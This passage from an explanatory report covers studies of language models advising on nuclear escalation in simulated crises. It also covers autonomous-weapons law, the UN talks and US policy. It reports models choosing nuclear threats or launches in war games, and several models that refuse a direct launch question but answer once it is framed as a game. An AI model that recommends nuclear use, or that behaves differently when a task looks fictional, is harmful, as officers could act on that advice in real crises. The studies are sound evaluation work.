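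In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them. The main measure was how often a model chose either nuclear option. This ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both are Chinese models, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to this rate. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 percent of answers, but also the highest rate of no escalation, at 58 percent.

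On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

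Many answers changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts. For 24 percent of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This figure was 13 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for DeepSeek.

Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not necessarily show it on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time.

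The benchmark's rates are per answer, while Payne's are per game. His games averaged 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). Repetition therefore explains only part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent.

### The same model in different tests

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Rian Touchent of the Sorbonne. Touchent told nine models that they were advising a country in the last round of a strategy game. Only their side had nuclear weapons. A strike guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians.

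| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | Reached the tactical level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, often with higher stakes | Reached the tactical level in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision on behalf of a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One decision in a game, with no retaliation possible | Launched in 100% of English runs |

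In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 launched a strike even when its side was certain to win without one. Calling the model restrained or aggressive without describing the test would therefore be misleading.

Small changes in wording also affect how often a model launches. In the same easy-win situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent also tested English prompts that specified which language to reason in, an instruction that added no information about the crisis. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

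Two later sets of simulations produced less nuclear use, or more limited use, than Payne's. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes games between two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models could write their own moves and set their own goals. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's because they let the models write their own moves and did not assign them goals.

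RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes simulations of realistic conflicts, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. The models first used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, rather than when their state was close to collapse. The strikes were usually limited, and most simulations ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay gives no rates, so the results are not directly comparable with Payne's 95 percent.

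### What the results can show

A model may treat a simulated crisis as fiction. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's choice to strike in a game may therefore be weak evidence of what it would advise in a real war. But military staffs also plan with hypothetical scenarios, so a model that recommends a strike whenever a crisis looks like a game could do so in a staff exercise, and officers might carry its ideas into a real plan.

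The list of actions offered to a model can also distort the result. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some apparent refusals to cooperate may therefore have occurred because the list didn't include conditional cooperation. Models chose "None of the above" less often in answers about escalation, in 12 of 64 cases.

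*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces escalation to the texts models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This account is plausible, but it does not explain why the models at Livermore found peaceful ways out until they were given an aggressive goal.

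It is also hard to judge how much escalation is too much, because few studies put people in the same crisis as the models. The benchmark has no human answers, and Payne's tournament had no human players. The 1983 American war game Proud Prophet, played by people, also ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does compare six recent models with participants in four university simulations, but people in a university course may choose differently from experienced officials.

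No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support.

Advice is therefore the more realistic danger. In a crisis, officers may have only minutes to check a model's answer, and inconsistent advice adds to the risk. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one gets that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). That officer may report it as the AI's assessment without knowing that other officers got milder advice.

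### Experiments that would separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would take a few hundred runs. Researchers would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary whether the model picks moves from a list or writes its own, and whether it receives a goal or sets one. They could usefully also present the same crisis sometimes as a game and sometimes as ordinary staff work. They should switch off the accidents and keep the deadline the same throughout.

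| Main cause of escalation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model's training | Escalation stays high in every version |
| The list of actions | Escalation falls when the model writes its own moves |
| The assigned goal | Escalation falls when the model sets its own goal |
| Treating the crisis as fiction | Escalation falls when the task looks like staff work |

With 100 runs of each version, a fall in nuclear use from 70 to 50 percent would be about three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Several causes may matter, and the same experiment would show how they combine. Having teams of officers play the identical crisis would provide the missing comparison with humans.

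A second experiment would have to test whether the models' advice changes what people do. Researchers could randomly give some teams of officers no AI adviser, some a model that tends to recommend force, and some a model that tends to recommend restraint. Half the teams in each group would have five minutes to decide, and the rest would have an hour. If all the teams made similar choices, a model's tendency to recommend force would matter little as long as people make the decisions. If only the hurried teams followed the model that recommended force, giving officers more time might do more good than retraining the model.

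## Rules on autonomous weapons and whether they can work

Governments could adopt rules that give officers more time to decide or that limit what a weapon may attack on its own. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war cover them, and the United States has a policy that regulates them without banning any.

### What the laws of war already require

The laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines. If a commander wants to send a loitering munition to search ten square kilometres of farmland for one model of tank, three duties govern the attack.

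The rule of distinction requires forces to attack only fighters and military objectives, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A commander who uses an autonomous munition against tanks needs good grounds for believing that it can distinguish a tank from a combine harvester in the area and weather where it will be used. The law sets no maximum error rate, but it forbids any weapon that its users cannot aim at a specific military target.

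The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software may be able to count the people near a tank, but the value of destroying the tank depends on the battle. A tank heading for an undefended bridge matters far more than one with a broken engine. Before launch, the commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage for every place where the munition might find a tank, and that judgement may be wrong an hour later.

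The principle of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the means of attack that best spares civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can cancel an attack by an autonomous weapon whose radio link has failed, but that does not excuse a commander who chose that weapon when he could have used one that stays in contact.

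Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires states to review each new weapon before using it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Software complicates the review because an update can change the weapon after lawyers have approved it. To speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon has told its lawyers to finish them generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be enough time to review a new version of a familiar jammer, but it is very little for a gun that picks its own targets.

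These duties already make it illegal to send a robot into a crowded town if it cannot tell fighters from residents. They do not specify how much testing and supervision is enough, so two armies can set different standards and each claim to be acting lawfully.

### The UN talks

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. The group's deadline was 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suspended the deadline that evening, and the group adopted its report by consensus early the next morning.

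In den Bosch described the main elements at a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
- confirmation that the laws of war apply to them, with related prohibitions and restrictions
- a requirement for control and human judgement, to ensure that attacks comply with the law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its use and likely effects
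- measures on responsibility and accountability

Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also refers only to the laws of war, not all international law. This matters for police use because human rights law sets stricter limits on killing there.

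The consensus is weaker than it appears. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" only restates a state's existing duties. It also insisted that control and human judgement do not require constant direct control of a weapon. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", while Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

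Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. It did not settle whether the accord would be binding.

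Supporters could try to start negotiations without the objectors' agreement. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65, and 70 parties already favour negotiations. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus. Opponents could attend and block a protocol, so a treaty they oppose would probably have to come from outside the convention.

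### Why governments disagree

Treaty supporters want one set of rules instead of many national ones. Austria argued in September that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle, many more than have backed immediate negotiations.

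Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. It told the same meeting that existing law fully applies to them, that people must control them, and that each state should choose how to exercise that control. It also argued that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war.

The United States takes a similar view of the benefits. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. US officials have said that the country may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do, a milder form of de Garis's argument. In September the American delegation praised the agreed text but wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It suggested a mandate of several years, with specialist subgroups.

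Russia and the United States are right that the law already applies, but that does not answer Austria's complaint that states can interpret it so differently. The humanitarian argument also depends on evidence that no army has published. The American request for technical work is more persuasive because the September text leaves out rules on modified weapons, a gap that France also noted. But two more years of expert meetings will help only if governments then agree to something, and Russia showed no sign of changing its position.

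Other military powers are hard to place in either camp. China welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate by consensus. India supported further discussion but warned against stigmatising new technology. Lex International, which funds campaign work, named India, Israel, the United States and Russia as key opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

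### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is more detailed than anything states have agreed in Geneva. It requires protection against tampering, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

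Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Whether a weapon needs this approval depends on its intended use:

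| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that hunts for a type of vehicle | Yes |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects people and fires | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | No |
| Drone meant to attack only what an operator has picked | No |

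The directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment ("materiel"). An autonomous weapon meant to attack people therefore always needs senior review, even if a person supervises it. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

The directive bans no kind of autonomous weapon. The armed forces may use any that the officials approve, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy serious but inadequate. The public cannot judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the policy, because it has disclosed very little about which weapons it has reviewed. Congress should know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous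 weapons it has approved and deployed, and to tell Congress about any waiver.

### The overdue revision

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. It also ordered a yearly review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. No revised text was public in early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, since the law requires it to inform the defence committees of a change within 30 days but does not require it to inform the public.

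Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that haste could do harm beyond the immediate casualties. If an American robot killed people in a country that hosts US forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too soon. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition, is less worried. He told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

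A good reason to write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law is that when officials describe it as stricter than it is, they make it easier to loosen unnoticed. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive doesn't require this, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out.

### The 2027 defence bill

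The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn much of the directive into law. Its clauses largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two senior Democrats, Coons and Reed (2026), and the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and end its attack, fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and the weapon must keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

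The records would be more useful to an investigator than the bill's general language about human judgement, which it doesn't define. It is easier to check whether a log exists than whether judgement was "appropriate". The bill also supports the technology, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It gives much of the oversight to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to consider similar issues when it updates the directive.

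None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill and had not returned to it by mid-November. Committee staff were then negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so a lapse might only delay the clauses he helped to write.

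### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Senate bill does contain one outright ban, on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

Rival states have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons than on any other limit on autonomous weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections, but both leaders had strong reasons to mean it, because neither gains from a machine that can start a nuclear war without his approval.

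The statement covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an automated warning remains formally in control, but everything that president knows may have come from software. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised more broadly to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. A similar promise from China and Russia would cover the warning systems that produced the false alarm of 1983, but it would be harder to keep because software already filters the data that warning officers see.

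### Can a treaty define the weapons it bans?

A treaty banning some autonomous weapons needs a definition, a way to detect breaches and the support of the countries that matter most. The September text shows that states can agree on a definition, which used to look like the hardest part.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The final wording also defines such a weapon by what it "is capable of". In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose and had not adopted them. A drone that could attack alone therefore counts as autonomous even if its owner has ordered it to wait for permission. The Pentagon's directive also takes intended use into account and exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from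 senior review if it has no mode meant for autonomous attacks.

The group also addressed the problem of the tank formation. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the machine chooses within it, the weapon is autonomous. This follows the Pentagon's distinction fairly closely, which may help explain why the United States accepted it.

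But the agreed description covers a ship's missile defences as well as a drone that hunts people, and almost nobody wants to ban missile defences. A treaty would have to specify which of these weapons are illegal. The September text restricts weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but those were already illegal. To add something new, states would have to define the illegal weapons more clearly, for example as those that target people.

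### Can anyone detect a breach?

A ban holds only if cheating is likely to be discovered. In the simple game between two ministries, each gets 3 if both abstain and 2 if both build, while one that builds alone gets 4. Suppose both promise to abstain, and a cheat's rival finds out with probability d and then builds too. The cheat gets 4(1 − d) + 2d on average, or 4 − 2d, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. Keeping the promise is therefore better only if d is above one half. The chance of discovery has to be higher still if the cheat would have a long lead before its rival caught up.

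Inspectors could detect forbidden hardware by checking drones at random. If 1 percent of a fleet carried a forbidden part, checking 300 drones would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This method does not work for software, because the owner can load a permitted version before the inspectors arrive and replace it after they leave.

Records of attacks are more promising. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies save evidence of human control over each attack and give an international body a cryptographic code calculated from that record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If another state complained about a strike, investigators could ask for the original record and check it against the code. This would catch an army that rewrote its records after a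 scandal, but not one that faked them from the start or denied that the strike was its own.

Captured weapons can also provide evidence, which gives the September definition an advantage. Wreckage from Libya could not show whether a person had chosen the Kargu-2's targets, but Ukrainian specialists who took apart a Russian V2U found a computer that could search for targets. A ban on owning drones with this capability would therefore be easier to check than a ban on using it, but it would also cover many drones that a person normally controls. An army could still evade this ban by keeping the forbidden software in storage until war began.

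Detecting violations is therefore the weakest part of the case for a broad ban, though treaties can influence behaviour without detection. The ban on blinding lasers also has no inspections.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite two earlier bans as models. They succeeded in different ways, and autonomous weapons differ from both.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
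|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1997 | 1995 | No ban yet |
| Defining feature | A person's presence sets it off | Designed to blind permanently | Capable of selecting and attacking targets alone |
| Use before the ban | Very wide | Almost none | Some, but the extent is unclear |
| Evidence of a breach | Mines in the ground | Eye injuries and captured lasers | May look the same as remote control |
| United States, Russia and China | None joined | All joined | United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty |

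Governments banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. The weapons were horrifying and not very useful, since a soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy at the same distance. The ban also covers only lasers designed to blind, so armies could keep equipment they wanted, such as laser rangefinders, which can damage an eye but are not designed to. A ban based on capability, like the September description, would have covered rangefinders and probably lost the support of the major powers.

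Willing states can agree on a ban without those powers, as they did with anti-personnel mines. After talks under the CCW produced only restrictions in 1996, Canada and its partners negotiated a full ban outside it within about a year. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also influenced some countries that stayed out, including the United States, which hardly used such mines for decades.

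That success depended partly on peace. After years under the ban, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because Russia, which had never joined, had become more threatening and they feared an invasion. Ukraine would have even less reason to give up autonomous drones while Russia kept them.

A treaty without the United States, Russia, India and Israel could still discourage companies and banks from supporting autonomous weapons, and it would give critics in those countries a standard to cite. It would do little about the rivalry that worried de Garis, because the states most likely to build the weapons would be outside it. Major powers are more likely to join if a treaty allows the uses they value most, such as missile defence.

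### Narrower rules

Limiting the area and time in which an autonomous weapon may search can greatly reduce mistakes without banning any weapon. Suppose that one civilian vehicle that a drone's software might confuse with a target appears in each square kilometre every two hours on average, and that the drone wrongly attacks 2 percent of these vehicles. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours would meet 100 of them and attack two, on average. One that searches 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes would make an average of one mistake in every 100 missions.

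Limiting the search also means the weapon finds fewer real targets, unless the commander already knows roughly where they are. Armies will dislike this, but the rule's main benefit is that it forces someone to study the area before launch. The Pentagon's directive already requires limits that match the commander's intentions. A treaty could add maximum limits, with different ones for open sea and towns. Outsiders could not easily check a weapon's settings, though a drone strike 40 kilometres from the launch area would be hard to explain.

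A ban on autonomous attacks against people has stronger moral support and is simpler to define. ICRC (2026) recommends it, together with a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank always meets that test, but a bridge or a farmer's truck becomes a military objective only because of how it is used, which is much harder for a machine to judge. A machine may also be unable to tell whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a shepherd or someone trying to surrender.

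Some people find it odd that the rule would protect soldiers on foot but not the crew inside a tank. Its purpose is to avoid the mistakes that machines are most likely to make, not to give infantry special protection. A more serious objection is that the Russian and Ukrainian armies would be giving up one of the most valuable uses of the technology, because both sides now attack mostly in small groups on foot. Other armies might accept the rule more easily. The Pentagon already gives its strictest review to autonomous weapons that target people, and the United States could ban them without affecting its missile-defence guns.

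Governments would give up the least by agreeing to test standards, because armies already have reason to avoid weapons that attack their own side. States could agree on how to test against jamming and deception, and on when a software update requires a new test, without having to reveal the results. The United States already proposes voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, and 58 states had endorsed its political declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024. But a government can drop voluntary standards in wartime, when its engineers are updating weapons fastest.

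Hotlines deal with accidents that testing misses. If a robot boat fires by mistake, its owner could call the other side at once, admit the fault and order its other boats to withdraw. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their navies, and kept them through the rest of the Cold War. But a hotline is useless if nobody answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A hotline also needs time to work, so one for robots should come with an agreement that they will not return fire automatically while the two governments are talking.
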